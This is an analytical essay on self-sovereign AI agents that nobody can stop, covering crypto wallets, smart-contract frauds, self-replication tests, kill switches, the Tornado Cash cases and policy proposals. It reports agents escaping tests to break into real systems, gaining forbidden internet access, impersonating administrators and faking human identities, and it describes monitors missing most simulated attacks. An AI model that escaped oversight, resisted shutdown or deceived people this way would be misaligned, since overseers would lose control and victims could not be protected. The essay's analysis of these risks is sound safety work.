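An agent can also grow richer without becoming more intelligent. The best-known example in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2026) is Truth Terminal. After someone told it about a new token, it began promoting the token on X, and its holdings rose to more than $1 million. It ran on an ordinary open-weight model, and the increase came from thousands of people who found the agent funny or hoped to get rich. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, controlled the money, but an unstoppable agent would have kept it.

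The reply is right about the typical agent, and most agents will never have Truth Terminal's luck. But suppose, with invented numbers, that builders release 1,000 agents with $1,000 each, that 990 go broke, and that ten end up with $1 million each, as Truth Terminal did. Those ten then hold $10 million, ten times what all the agents had at the start. Judging the risk by a typical agent on its first day would miss the few that end up with nearly all the money.

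An agent with money can also buy other things it lacks, such as a better model, more machines and more time. It can even hire people. Qu and colleagues note that websites already let agents do this for tasks in the physical world. An agent that can't write convincing code or visit a bank might hire somebody who can. So an agent's skill at release does little to limit what it can do once it is rich.

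A small improvement in an agent's ability can also turn decline into growth. Qu and colleagues observe that a family of copies persists when it adds new copies faster than others take old ones down. Suppose an agent has ten copies and hosts shut down 20 per cent of them each month. If it can afford to replace only 10 per cent a month, it will have about three copies left after a year. If it can add 30 per cent, it will have about 31 copies. An agent in the second case may only have a slightly better way of earning money or a slightly cheaper model. This effect conflicts with the weakness reply's implicit assumption that harm rises gradually with ability.

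Other people can also reuse an agent's code. Open-source toolkits already let developers give an agent a wallet, as Marino and Juels describe, and builders of unstoppable agents have to publish the rest of the code for attestation to convince anyone. Anyone can then launch the same design with a stronger model, more money and a worse purpose.

Builders can answer that a capable developer could write such code anyway, and that they are not to blame for what others do with it. Both points have some force, particularly now that AI models can do much of the programming. Still, the published design works with any model, so the original agent's weakness is a defense of that agent only and does not limit what copies can do.

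### Harm that takes little intelligence

Even an agent that stays weak can have large effects, just as a toddler who can't drive can still release a car's handbrake. The risk depends on what the agent can access and whether anyone can undo what it does.

Marino and Juels argue that cryptocurrency gives AI agents ways to do harm that a bank account would not. A bank can refuse a payment, freeze an account or reverse a mistake, but usually nobody can do these things on a blockchain. Agents can also use smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold money and pay it out automatically. Once a contract is deployed, even its author generally can't change the code.

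Their main example is an agent told to increase its holdings. The agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, which pays early investors with the deposits of later ones. This takes little originality, because such schemes are old. The agent may then run out of money, or its host may turn it off, but the contract remains on the blockchain and can go on taking deposits. An off switch for the agent would not stop the scheme, so the contract would need its own.

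The same example shows that the amount of money an agent has doesn't limit the damage it can do. Suppose an agent with $500 sets up a contract that takes $200 each from ten people a month for three years. The contract would take $72,000, or 144 times what the agent started with. The loss depends on how many people trust the contract and for how long.

Weakness can even make an agent more dangerous. A less capable agent is more likely to misread an instruction or send money to the wrong address, and no one can reverse the payment. It is also easier to fool, so a clever attacker can use it to carry out schemes it could not devise itself. Marino and Juels point out that attackers may be able to make an agent act harmfully without controlling it, as people did on a small scale when they flooded a Spore.fun agent's feed.

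They also worry that a smart contract can promise a reward and pay it automatically. Someone who does illegal work for a stranger normally risks not being paid. A contract removes that risk, so an agent with money could attract helpers who don't trust it, don't know it is an AI, and might still claim the reward after the agent has gone. Honest suppliers might also serve it for the same reason.

Marino and Juels argue for more research. Their pyramid scheme is imaginary, and they don't estimate how often any of this will happen. They acknowledge limits on such harm. Exchanges can check customers who want to turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money, the public record of payments helps investigators, and a contract's author can build in a way to halt it. They add that some people consider the underlying fears about AI "overblown".

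Human fraudsters can already do everything on the list, as a sceptic might point out, which is why the harms are plausible even for a weak agent. But the police can arrest a human fraudster, who at least knows what the scheme does. If an agent stumbles into a profitable fraud, its maker may not have intended it, may have stopped watching and may be unable to intervene. Blockchain payments would also be risky for an agent with an off switch, but somebody could turn it off before it launched a second scheme.

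### What agents could do by late 2026

The reply also depends on how weak agents are. The tests most relevant to unstoppable agents measure whether an AI system can copy itself and keep the copies running. RepliBench, a benchmark from the AI Security Institute, splits this into smaller tasks, such as obtaining computing power or a model's parameters. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on a set of 11 tasks, and by summer 2025 two models were succeeding more than 60 per cent of the time.

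Models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access. The AI Security Institute judged at the time that they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete every stage in order without anyone noticing. An agent with an independent 60 per cent chance of passing each of four stages would complete all four only about 13 per cent of the time. Even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate in the real world or would try to without instructions, according to the institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

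Later tests combined the stages. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that, in experiments by the nonprofit Palisade Research, the best models' success rate at replicating onto other computers rose from 6 to 81 per cent within a year. Each target had a security flaw for the agent to find. But according to the website Live in the Future, the model that scored 81 per cent, Claude Opus 4.6, was installing a copy of a different, open-weight model. The best result for a model copying itself was 33 per cent, by an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, less than a hundredth the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

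The Anthropic warning that Kurtzer criticised is even more recent. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole self-replication process in simplified tests. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer managed many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect these small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

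The critics are right that the researchers simplified the experiment considerably. In the main experiment, GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated devices in four out of five trials, but the devices did not require a login, and the model directing the process ran on a separate server because it was too big to run on the devices. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters story, also notes that the researchers had removed some security steps. Zhou and Freeman themselves treat the result as an upper limit on what would happen in the real world.

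Slow hardware would also be an obstacle. The Dispute Index reports that when the same researchers spread a 26-billion-parameter model over 15 cheap television boxes, it produced 0.39 word fragments a second. At that speed, 20,000 fragments of reasoning would take over 14 hours. Such an agent could post on social media but could hardly compete at trading. Kurtzer is right that none of this amounts to an AI system spreading by itself in the wild. But the simplifications don't explain the rise in scores on RepliBench or in Palisade's experiments, where models improved at the same kind of task.

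Replication tests are also an imperfect measure of how hard an agent would be to stop, because they assume that it has to escape or break in. A maker who wants an agent to be unstoppable can give it a model, pay for its first machines and open its accounts. The agent may then never need to hack anything if it can pay its bills. It could therefore last longer than an agent that scores the same in the tests but starts without this help.

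Qu and colleagues describe four levels that such an agent would pass through. At the first, a person pays for the agent and can end it at any time. At the second, it covers its own costs but depends on one host. At the third, it can replace lost copies, and at the fourth, it can also adapt its methods when conditions change. They wrote that fully self-sovereign agents did not yet exist, and that most decentralised agents relied on a single source of income, usually the sale of joke tokens. But Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that today's best systems may already have the abilities required.

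The evidence supports something in between. Models can now perform most of the separate steps, at least in tests, but nobody has shown an agent covering its own costs for years while hosts and platforms try to remove it. Good behaviour under test is not a reason for confidence either, because in 2026 agents under evaluation repeatedly acted against real organisations or their systems, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) and the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describe. Most agents sold or demonstrated today may be too weak to matter, but it would be rash to predict that the same agents will still be too weak in 2028.

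### Experiments that the reply supports

The reply's premise fails for an agent meant to run indefinitely, but the reply is a good defence of experiments that end before the agent can change much. A month-long run of an agent with a small budget is reasonable, even if no single person can stop it during that month. New models may come out during the run, but the maker can at least judge how much harm the agent could do with what is already available.

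The limits have to apply throughout the run. An agent given only $500 at launch can end up with far more, because anyone can send money to its wallet, as Truth Terminal's supporters did. A spending limit works better. If the wallet itself blocks payments beyond a total of $20 a day, the agent can spend at most $600 in 30 days, however much people send it. Marino and Juels recommend setting spending limits, testing agents before they get access to a blockchain, requiring other parties to approve certain payments, and having a way to stop any contract an agent creates.

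| Limit | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent shuts down after a month | Years of growth and better models | Someone else may launch the code again |
| The wallet allows only small daily payments | Donations or profits making the agent powerful | The agent can still mislead people or encourage them to spend their own money |
| One model, sealed inside the enclave | An upgrade during the run | Clever people can still manipulate the agent |
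| No new smart contracts, or only ones that somebody can halt | Harm that continues after the agent has stopped | Payments already made |

A maker can put all of these rules in the published code, where strangers can check them. But fixed limits, including an expiry date, can't respond to an emergency. If an agent with a 30-day limit starts a fraud on the second day, it can keep running for another 28 days. A careful maker would therefore add a shared way to stop the agent unless its access is very limited.

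The experiments so far yielded their lessons quickly, in a week for TEE_HEE and about five months for Spore.fun. A builder may object that short experiments can't show how agents behave over the long term, but where a longer study is useful, the builder can restart the agent each month with its memory intact. The builder then decides twelve times a year, instead of once, whether to run the agent, and each time can consider what it has done, how much money it has attracted and which models have come out since. If the agent is no longer weak, the builder can choose not to restart it.

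## Whether early unstoppable agents set a dangerous precedent

Even an experiment that ends after a month leaves behind its published code and its example, and critics fear that others will follow with stronger agents. The word "precedent" covers several ways one agent could make the next more likely. It could leave tools that make the next one easier to build, change what users ask for, put pressure on competitors, or get regulators and the public used to agents that nobody can stop. These are causal claims, so testing them means asking whether later agents would have been rarer or safer without the early ones.

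### Cheaper tools

The claim about tools would have strong support if later builders had reused an early agent's code and could not easily have managed without it. Nous Research did publish TEE_HEE's source code and invite readers to try it. But the TEE_HEE team had built on Dstack, a framework from Phala for running ordinary packaged software in an enclave. Eight weeks after the date on TEE_HEE's code, a team from Phala launched Spore.fun on the company's own servers.

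Phala's framework came before both TEE_HEE and Spore.fun, so Spore.fun might have launched on the same day even if TEE_HEE had never existed.

Many of the other parts of an unstoppable agent come from companies with no particular interest in such agents. Nous Research notes that many technology giants already run part of their login systems in enclaves, for compliance and privacy. Roberts (2026) reports in *The AI industry 'hates crypto people'* that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, now lets businesses charge AI agents in a dollar stablecoin. Demand from ordinary customers probably does far more to lower the price of enclaves and agent payments than a few experiments with unstoppable agents could.

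TEE_HEE added a tested procedure for taking an account away from its own maker. A builder can now copy that procedure instead of working out every way the maker could get back in. This saves some work, but not much, because a competent programmer with a good AI model could probably write something similar.

The precedent would be larger if platforms made the procedure unnecessary. Nous Research suggests that autonomous agents could easily run on X, TikTok or the payments company Stripe if those platforms ran part of their login systems in enclaves that outsiders could check. If a large platform did this for such agents, that would be much better evidence of a precedent than a few people reusing a script.

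### Human access as a defect

Nous Research called for "a new standard for agents' provable autonomy". Its announcement compares a controllable agent to a puppet, a child on training wheels, and a tightrope walker whose safety ropes spoil the show. If users came to think this way, they would see a maker who kept an off switch as selling an inferior product.

Evidence that early unstoppable agents were setting a precedent would include users choosing agents without human access, users paying more for them, or marketplaces refusing to list any others. The best-known cases suggest that users care much less than builders do about whether humans can intervene. People bought tokens linked to Truth Terminal, whose wallet Andy Ayrey managed, and to Spore.fun, whose developers apparently had a kill switch, though some buyers may not have known about it. Buyers seem to have wanted entertainment and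 profit more than proof that nobody could interfere.

The standard is also less strict in practice than it sounds, since TEE_HEE met it while its makers could still shut it down. The risk is that people will remember the slogan about independence and forget that the makers could still do this.

Roberts describes a rival standard called "proof of control", which is being developed by the Advanced AI Society, a group led by Tricia Wang. Agents would have to prove that they are authorized to do whatever they are doing, and could not falsify their own logs. Wang argues that people cannot check trillions of transactions by hand, so machines must check other machines, and that the public should not have to trust AI companies or the evaluators they choose. The group's tools include blockchains and zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind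 it.

Many of the group's members come from the blockchain industry and could gain from the idea. But its advisers include the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, and the Linux Foundation, a major supporter of open-source software, hosts the first version of the standard. Developers may not use it, but it shows that people can use the technology behind unstoppable agents to prove that somebody is in charge.

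### Competition

Supervision uses computing power and can interrupt work, which gives competitors a reason to do without it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the models it watches. On that figure, a company that skipped monitoring could run about 120 agents with the computing power a competitor needs to run and monitor 100. OpenAI also expects its teams to pause an activity if they receive a top-priority alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. A trading agent that halted for every such alert might lose customers to one that never did.

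Nearly all of this cost comes from watching the agent and responding to alerts. An unused off switch costs very little, so competition mostly gives companies a reason to cut monitoring rather than remove the switch. Less monitoring is also dangerous, but critics of unstoppable agents describe a different danger.

Many customers also want a way to stop their agents, and businesses that have to answer for what their agents do will often pay for one. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account.

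In decentralised finance, competition may instead push makers to remove off switches, because depositors worry that a maker will steal their money. Good evidence of this would be depositors moving their money out of agents that somebody can stop, or makers citing competition as their reason for removing a switch. But Spore.fun's developers chose to add a kill switch, and Ayrey looked for trustees.

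### Getting used to them

If people worry less about unstoppable agents as they get used to them, we would expect regulators to react less strongly to later agents than they did to similar earlier ones, and the public to become more tolerant in surveys. But few people have dealt with an unstoppable agent, so there has been little chance to get used to them.

People are getting used to AI agents in general. Roberts reports that the trading app Robinhood has added OpenAI and Anthropic agents that its 29 million customers can use to buy and sell shares. Those agents depend on companies that can cut them off. People who use them could come to assume that every agent has an off switch, which may be a bigger problem than knowingly accepting agents without one. According to Axios, President Trump said that we "always have something to stop them", and an official who believes that has no reason to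 ask whether a particular agent can be stopped.

### The slippery-slope criticism

Builders can reply that this is a slippery-slope argument, in which a harmless first step supposedly leads by stages to disaster. Such arguments are often weak because every stage has to happen. If there are four stages and each has a 70 per cent chance of following from the last, the chance of disaster is only 24 per cent.

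Calling the critics' argument a slippery slope does not refute it, because tools, user demand, competition and familiarity are alternative routes, and any one of them could lead someone to release a capable unstoppable agent that nobody would otherwise have released. If each route had a 20 per cent chance of doing so, and the routes were independent, the chance that at least one would do so would be 59 per cent. The 20 per cent figure is invented, and it looks too high for some of the routes given how thin the evidence is. The routes are also not independent, since one well-enforced law could make all of them less likely to lead to such a release.

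Builders might also say that fringe art projects do not set norms for leading laboratories. Wang, who knows both industries, told Roberts that people in AI hate people in crypto and write off anyone who mentions a blockchain. This is one person's impression, but laboratories with that attitude probably wouldn't take their safety norms from such projects. Other people could still follow the example, however. Small groups can already download open-weight models that are only months behind the best closed ones, and they don't need a laboratory's approval to put one in an enclave.

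A more optimistic reply is that early failures will be visible and prompt people to act. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 supports this. In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, its models got past the controls meant to contain them and broke into systems at Hugging Face. In its August account, OpenAI says it immediately paused certain work in its research clusters. It later stopped some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold, which it says greatly set back its research.

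However, OpenAI could pause those models because it controlled the machines they ran on. If an unstoppable agent did something similar, it might keep running while people argued about how to respond. Failures as small as Spore.fun's are also unlikely to alarm legislators. Early failures can help only if they are serious enough to attract attention but mild enough to survive.

### What laboratories and governments did in 2026

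In late 2026 the leading laboratories were mostly tightening their own controls, whereas one would expect them to be loosening those controls if unstoppable agents were setting norms for them.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes overlapping safeguards for every stage from training to public release, including a central system for stopping models in its research clusters. OpenAI's *Control Room* says this system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says the system acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop into a program. The delay occurs because the infrastructure stores each permission to run briefly before rechecking it, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

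The system also stops the models' output if Control Room itself fails. An unstoppable agent, by contrast, is meant to keep running if its maker disappears.

A fast switch still depends on somebody deciding to use it. In September 2026, a research agent at OpenAI gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work did not stop until two and a half hours after that. A 35-second halt would have saved time only after somebody decided to stop the work. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated.

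Microsoft's draft code of conduct, from September 2026, requires its models to accept shutdown. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. His first proposed guardrail, set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), is that AI does what people want and that they can tell when it is going wrong and step in. An agent designed so that nobody can step in would breach this guardrail.

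However, none of these commitments binds the builders of such agents. OpenAI's system covers its own research, Microsoft's code is a draft for its own models, and Burnham described an agreement he hopes to reach during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute, the British body that would help write the standards, is not seeking to mandate requirements. The commitments are also aimed mainly at frontier developers, while most of those launching agents in enclaves are small teams.

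The big companies don't have complete control over their own systems either. Axios points out that a powerful AI system runs on many computers, so unplugging one machine won't stop it. Companies are instead trying to detect bad behaviour, stop the agents and cut off the resources they need. Detection is still unreliable. When Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks over ten trials, the monitoring caught eight every time, 12 only sometimes and 20 never. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Anthropic has not fixed all of them.

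Salesforce's product stops an agent by blocking the credentials it needs for its task, which works because someone else can revoke them. An agent that generated its own wallet key inside an enclave would have at least one credential that nobody could revoke.

The trend in mainstream practice is therefore evidence that neither TEE_HEE nor Spore.fun has changed the norms of leading laboratories. It is much weaker evidence about small developers, who could be influenced by a successful example without anyone at OpenAI or Microsoft noticing.

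### Tornado Cash

The closest historical test is Tornado Cash, a program on Ethereum that its developers could not remove. It is a mixer, which hides who has paid whom. Foley & Lardner's *Tornado Cash and the Legality of Mixers* explains that public blockchains show assets moving between pseudonymous addresses. Anyone who links an address to a person can follow that person's money. Tornado Cash users pay a fixed sum into a shared pool and later withdraw the same sum to a new address, using a zero-knowledge proof to show that they made one of the deposits without revealing which one. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change or remove the main pools.

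In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said people had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. The project's website went offline, the code-hosting service GitHub removed its code, and Circle froze dollar tokens at the listed addresses. Usage fell sharply, but the pools kept working because computers across the Ethereum network still ran them.

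Six users challenged the sanctions, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them in November 2024 in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The law behind the sanctions lets the government block property in which a foreign person or organisation has an interest. The judges reasoned that property must be something people can own, and that an owner can keep others out. Nobody could keep anyone out of the unchangeable pools, so they were not property and the Treasury had no power to block them. The judges did not extend this to programs that somebody could still alter, and left it to Congress to update the law.

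The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025. The next month, a federal judge in Texas barred the department from enforcing the old sanctions.

The Fifth Circuit's reasoning sets a legal precedent that is awkward for critics of unstoppable agents. Under that reasoning, a program is open to sanctions if its developer keeps control of it, but may not be if the developer gives up control permanently. Builders could take that as a reason to remove any remaining way to stop an agent.

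Criminal law had the opposite effect, because prosecutors could still charge the developers. According to DeFi Education Fund's *U.S. v. Storm* (2026), an update from an industry advocacy group, the Justice Department indicted two of them, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, in 2023. In August 2025, after a four-week trial, a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business but could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) treated the conviction as a warning to developers and operators of mixers to find out whether they need a licence.

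Prosecutors decided in March 2026 to retry Storm on the two unresolved charges, which together carry up to 40 years in prison. DL News' *Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm faces retrial* notes that less than a week earlier, the Treasury had acknowledged that mixers can serve "legitimate financial privacy purposes". The Treasury had thus become more tolerant of mixers while prosecutors still sought to imprison a man who made one. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) gives the new date as 26 April 2027. As of late August 2026, the judge had not ruled on the acquittal request Storm filed in September 2025.

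A Dutch court was harsher on another developer, Alexey Pertsev, convicting him of money laundering in May 2024 and sentencing him to 64 months in prison. He appealed. The court reasoned that if he had wanted to be able to act against abuse, he should have built in a way to do it. On that view, removing the off switch makes a developer more to blame for what follows.

### What the law could reach

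Punishing the person who built a system does not necessarily stop the system. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that another appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who operated the mixer Bitcoin Fog. Someone has to keep such a service running, so imprisoning the operator can end it, but Tornado Cash's pools will work as before if Storm goes to prison.

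Legal action was more effective against the people and companies around the program, but this too had limits because the program kept attracting relayers, outside services that charge a fee to help users withdraw their money without exposing their addresses. The Block reports that one relayer in 2022 was Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis firm that helped the government build its case against Storm.

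An agent in an enclave depends on more people and companies than Tornado Cash does, which gives the law more to work with:

| Target | Tornado Cash | An agent in an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| The running program | Beyond the reach of any court, short of changing Ethereum itself | A court can order a known host to switch off its machine |
| Suppliers | The pools need none | Hosts, model companies and social platforms can all cut it off |
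| Money | Circle could freeze its own tokens but nobody could freeze ether | The same |
| Users | Americans risked punishment while the sanctions lasted | Customers can stay away, but victims may not know what they are dealing with |
| Makers | Prosecutors could charge them but not make them withdraw the program | The same, if the makers really have no access |

The Fifth Circuit's reasoning might not protect such an agent either. Anyone can use Tornado Cash's pools, but only the holder of a private key can spend the money in a wallet, and only the owner of a server decides who rents it, so wallets and servers look much more like ordinary property. It is harder to say who would own the wallet, because the maker has given up the key and an AI agent is not a legal person. The sanctions law also requires a foreign interest, which an American maker's abandoned agent might not have. No court in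 the Tornado Cash litigation had to answer these questions.

### Where the comparison fails

Tornado Cash always does the same thing, taking deposits and paying them out, and it cannot decide to defraud anyone. People cause all the harm done through it, so the authorities can at least pursue the thieves, even when they cannot shut down the program. If an agent gradually starts committing fraud on its own, there may be no human criminal to pursue.

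The Block reports that Storm's lawyers pointed to a Supreme Court ruling that Cox, an internet provider, was not responsible for customers who used its service to pirate music. Storm can argue that he, too, supplied a neutral tool that other people misused. The maker of a fraudulent agent would find that harder to argue, because the agent, not a customer, chose the victims.

An agent can also respond to enforcement. Tornado Cash's pools stayed at the same addresses while the Treasury sanctioned them, and their code could not change to evade the sanctions. A capable agent that learned of a court order could move its money into ether, rent a machine in another country and open new accounts before anyone enforced the order. It would still have more weak points than Tornado Cash, but they would not stay in the same place.

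Slow courts make this worse. Storm's retrial will begin four years and eight months after the sanctions, and the program at issue has not changed in that time. An agent released on the day of the sanctions could have changed its model many times by then, so a verdict about the agent its maker launched might be of little use in judging the one still running.

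## The view that such agents will come anyway, and what could be done about them

Dean Ball thinks that neither the law nor the restraint of careful developers will prevent agents that nobody can stop. In *On the Loose* (2026), an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he calls their arrival inevitable and asks how people should live with them. It doesn't follow that a builder achieves nothing by holding back, and Ball doesn't draw that conclusion, though a builder could use his prediction as an excuse to release such an agent.

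### Ball's argument

Ball begins with the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents reached the internet, but their model kept running on OpenAI's own computers, so somebody could have unplugged those as a last resort. He expects later agents to copy their models elsewhere, pay for the hardware themselves and spread across dozens of providers, which would leave no single place to shut them down.

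He thinks this is inevitable partly because businesses want agents that can work for a long time without help, and an agent that can do this already has much of what it needs to support itself. An agent with a long-term goal may protect its money, passwords and copies, even if it isn't conscious, because losing them would get in the way of the goal. Alignment training might make one company's agents less likely to behave like this, but nobody can impose such training on every AI company, and alignment is an unsolved problem anyway.

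An agent might escape from a company testing it or a customer using it, or somebody might let it go on purpose. Ball has met people, some of them well-resourced, who say they intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents, either as performance art or because they are convinced that mere mathematics can never be unsafe. He doesn't name them or say how many there are, and people often announce plans they never carry out. Still, the makers of TEE_HEE and Spore.fun had already tried something similar on a small scale, so the intention is easy to believe.

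Ball does not welcome self-sovereign agents, and he thinks that deliberately releasing one may one day count as a crime, or at least a grave sin. But he opposes banning them completely, because not all of them will be rogue. An agent might write software for paying customers, cover its own bills and harm nobody. If a ban kept it from earning money legally, it would still have to pay for computing power, and crime would be the obvious way to do so. Ball compares such a ban to the War on Drugs, which he says worsened many of the drug trade's problems.

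He instead proposes giving every agent a persistent identity, like the Social Security number an American keeps for life. Anyone dealing with an agent that acts for a person could trace it to that person, who would answer for what it did. An agent that acts for no one would have its own identity. It could keep trading as long as it obeyed the law, but if it committed crimes, legitimate businesses would refuse to deal with it and the authorities could freeze its assets.

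People would need identifiers too. Ball wants to protect anonymous speech, so a person could still post without giving a name, but could not anonymously rent large-scale computing power or order synthetic DNA. Agents with no responsible human would also face limits on what they could buy or operate in the physical world. (His example is an agent that buys up all the houses on his block and bulldozes them.)

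Nobody is close to building this system. Ball expects an attempt led by the US government to fail, and suggests that a company or non-profit that doesn't yet exist may have to build it.

### Whether abstaining is pointless

"Somebody will do it" means that there will be at least one such agent, but the harm depends on how many there are. Suppose that 50 groups could each release one, and that each independently has a 10 per cent chance of doing so this year. The chance of at least one release is 99.5 per cent, and the expected number is five. If warnings and laws halved each group's chance, at least one release would still be 92 per cent likely, but the expected number would fall to two and a half. Ball can't say whether there will be few such agents or vast numbers, and he thinks the answer depends partly on how people respond.

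Partial measures can also have disproportionately large effects. In the earlier example, based on Qu and colleagues' point about copies, hosts shut down 20 per cent of an agent's copies each month, and it still had about 31 after a year. If they shut down 35 per cent each month, it would have about five.

By Ball's own account, an agent released next year would meet no identity system, whereas one released in 2032 might meet a working one. The ability to detect a loss of control also needs time to develop. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that it has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. Delay is useful only if people use the time to work on identity systems and detection, but a builder who believes Ball has a good reason to wait.

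The people who might release an agent also differ in how long they could afford to run it. The busy agent in the earlier example spent about $28,500 a month on its model. At that rate, a hobbyist's $1,000 would last roughly a day, and $10 million would last 29 years. So if one of the wealthy people Ball met decides against releasing an agent, a hobbyist will not take their place.

Builders of such agents are still responsible for them even if someone else would have built them anyway. Somebody who steals a bicycle is still a thief, even if another thief would have taken it an hour later. The excuse is even worse for agents, because a second fraudulent agent finds additional victims instead of replacing the first agent. And if all 50 groups go ahead because each expects the others to, their expectations have helped to bring about the outcome.

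Ball's best answer would be to concede all this and talk about policy. Restraint works only on people who accept it. If 49 groups hold back, the one that doesn't may well be the least careful, and a country that had counted on everyone abstaining would have no way to trace that group's agent and no plan for dealing with it. Pursuing a ban that cannot fully work would also take political effort away from defences.

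If such agents will come anyway, that is a good reason to prepare for them, but it is no reason to release one. A careful builder might reply that the average agent will be worse if careful people abstain. That is true, but abstaining raises the total harm only if their well-behaved agents would have displaced criminal ones, for example by helping to catch them, and nobody has shown that they would.

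Some experts also reject claims of inevitability. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), they argue that people can test for the risks from language models and largely control them with familiar security and policy measures. This argument is less reassuring when people leave out the controls on purpose.

### Bans and blacklists

Ball's case against a ban is strongest against a law that forbids anyone to trade with self-sovereign agents, since a running agent could then earn money only illegally. A law against releasing them would apply to people, before the agent exists, and would give a running agent no new reason to steal. A country could punish the release and still let the agent do lawful work afterwards. Ball's remark about crime suggests this approach, although he doesn't set out such a law. But the releaser would then get what they wanted, an agent that runs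 indefinitely, so the penalty would have to outweigh that.

His blacklist partly shares the flaw he finds in a ban. An agent blacklisted for life can earn money only through crime and has nothing to lose by committing more. A fine or a temporary suspension would leave it some reason to obey the law.

A blacklist also works only if people can recognise the same agent twice. An agent could start a copy of itself with a new wallet and apply for a new identity, which a person with a Social Security number cannot do. Ball considers tying identities to the model instead, so that crimes by one agent could get every self-sovereign agent on the same model blacklisted. He hopes this would encourage the AI systems that help to develop new models to align them well. But it would also punish thousands of harmless agents that use a popular open-weight model, while the guilty agent might switch to a different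 model.

Agents could also pose as people. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that edited a wiki under a name made to look like its administrator's, and agents that invented human identities to deceive people in tests at the AI Security Institute. These incidents don't show that agents could pass a serious identity check, but agents would have a reason to try under a system that gives people more freedom than agents. Some people would presumably rent out their identities.

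Even a perfect identity system would only show which agent had committed a fraud. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists traceable identity and interruptibility as separate principles for managing agents, and Ball's scheme provides only the first.

### What can still reach a running agent

Other proposals differ most in what they could do after a release:

| Proposal | Before release | Once the agent is running |
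|---|---|---|
| Identities and a blacklist | May discourage releases, if agents need an identity to earn money | Cuts the agent off from businesses that check |
| An emergency response group | Prepares plans and contacts | Coordinates the companies that the agent depends on |
| Protocol rules | Give builders a reason to meet the entry conditions | Withhold payment or access within one system |
| Liability for the releaser | Deters people who have something to lose | Compensates victims, but does not stop the agent |
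| Duties on hosts and payment services | Keep out customers who won't identify themselves | Can turn off machines and freeze some money |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Requires a way to stop high-risk systems | Does little if the maker left none |

The response group comes from a report published in autumn 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Ben Hayum, Janet Egan and Caleb Withers wrote the report, which has the same title as Hu and Rong's paper, *Sovereign Agents*. *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post written by an AI agent, gives a fairly detailed summary of the CNAS report.

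According to Hermes, the report calls an agent persistent if it runs outside human control but pursues a fixed goal with an end point, and sovereign if it pursues its own survival indefinitely. A minimally sovereign agent can keep itself hosted and change its own aims. An agent with expanded sovereignty can also acquire resources, increase its numbers, coordinate with other agents, resist shutdown and improve itself. Euronews' *'Sovereign AI agents' could evade every kill switch and threaten national security* (2026) sums up the worry as agents that never stop, rather than agents that go rogue on a task.

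The report's evidence is a series of incidents in summer 2026, when agents from several leading companies escaped from security tests and attacked real systems. Those agents had narrow tasks, so they were persistent at most. The incidents show that agents can escape, but not that escaped agents will try to survive indefinitely.

Those definitions also don't quite fit agents that are deliberately made unstoppable. Suppose somebody seals a trading agent in enclaves on many machines and permanently instructs it to increase its holdings. Its aims never change, so it lacks one of the two abilities that minimal sovereignty requires, yet nobody can stop it. The report recommends that Congress make people who release sovereign agents liable for the resulting harm. A law that used the report's definition might not cover this agent's maker, so it would be safer to base liability on whether the releaser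 can stop the agent.

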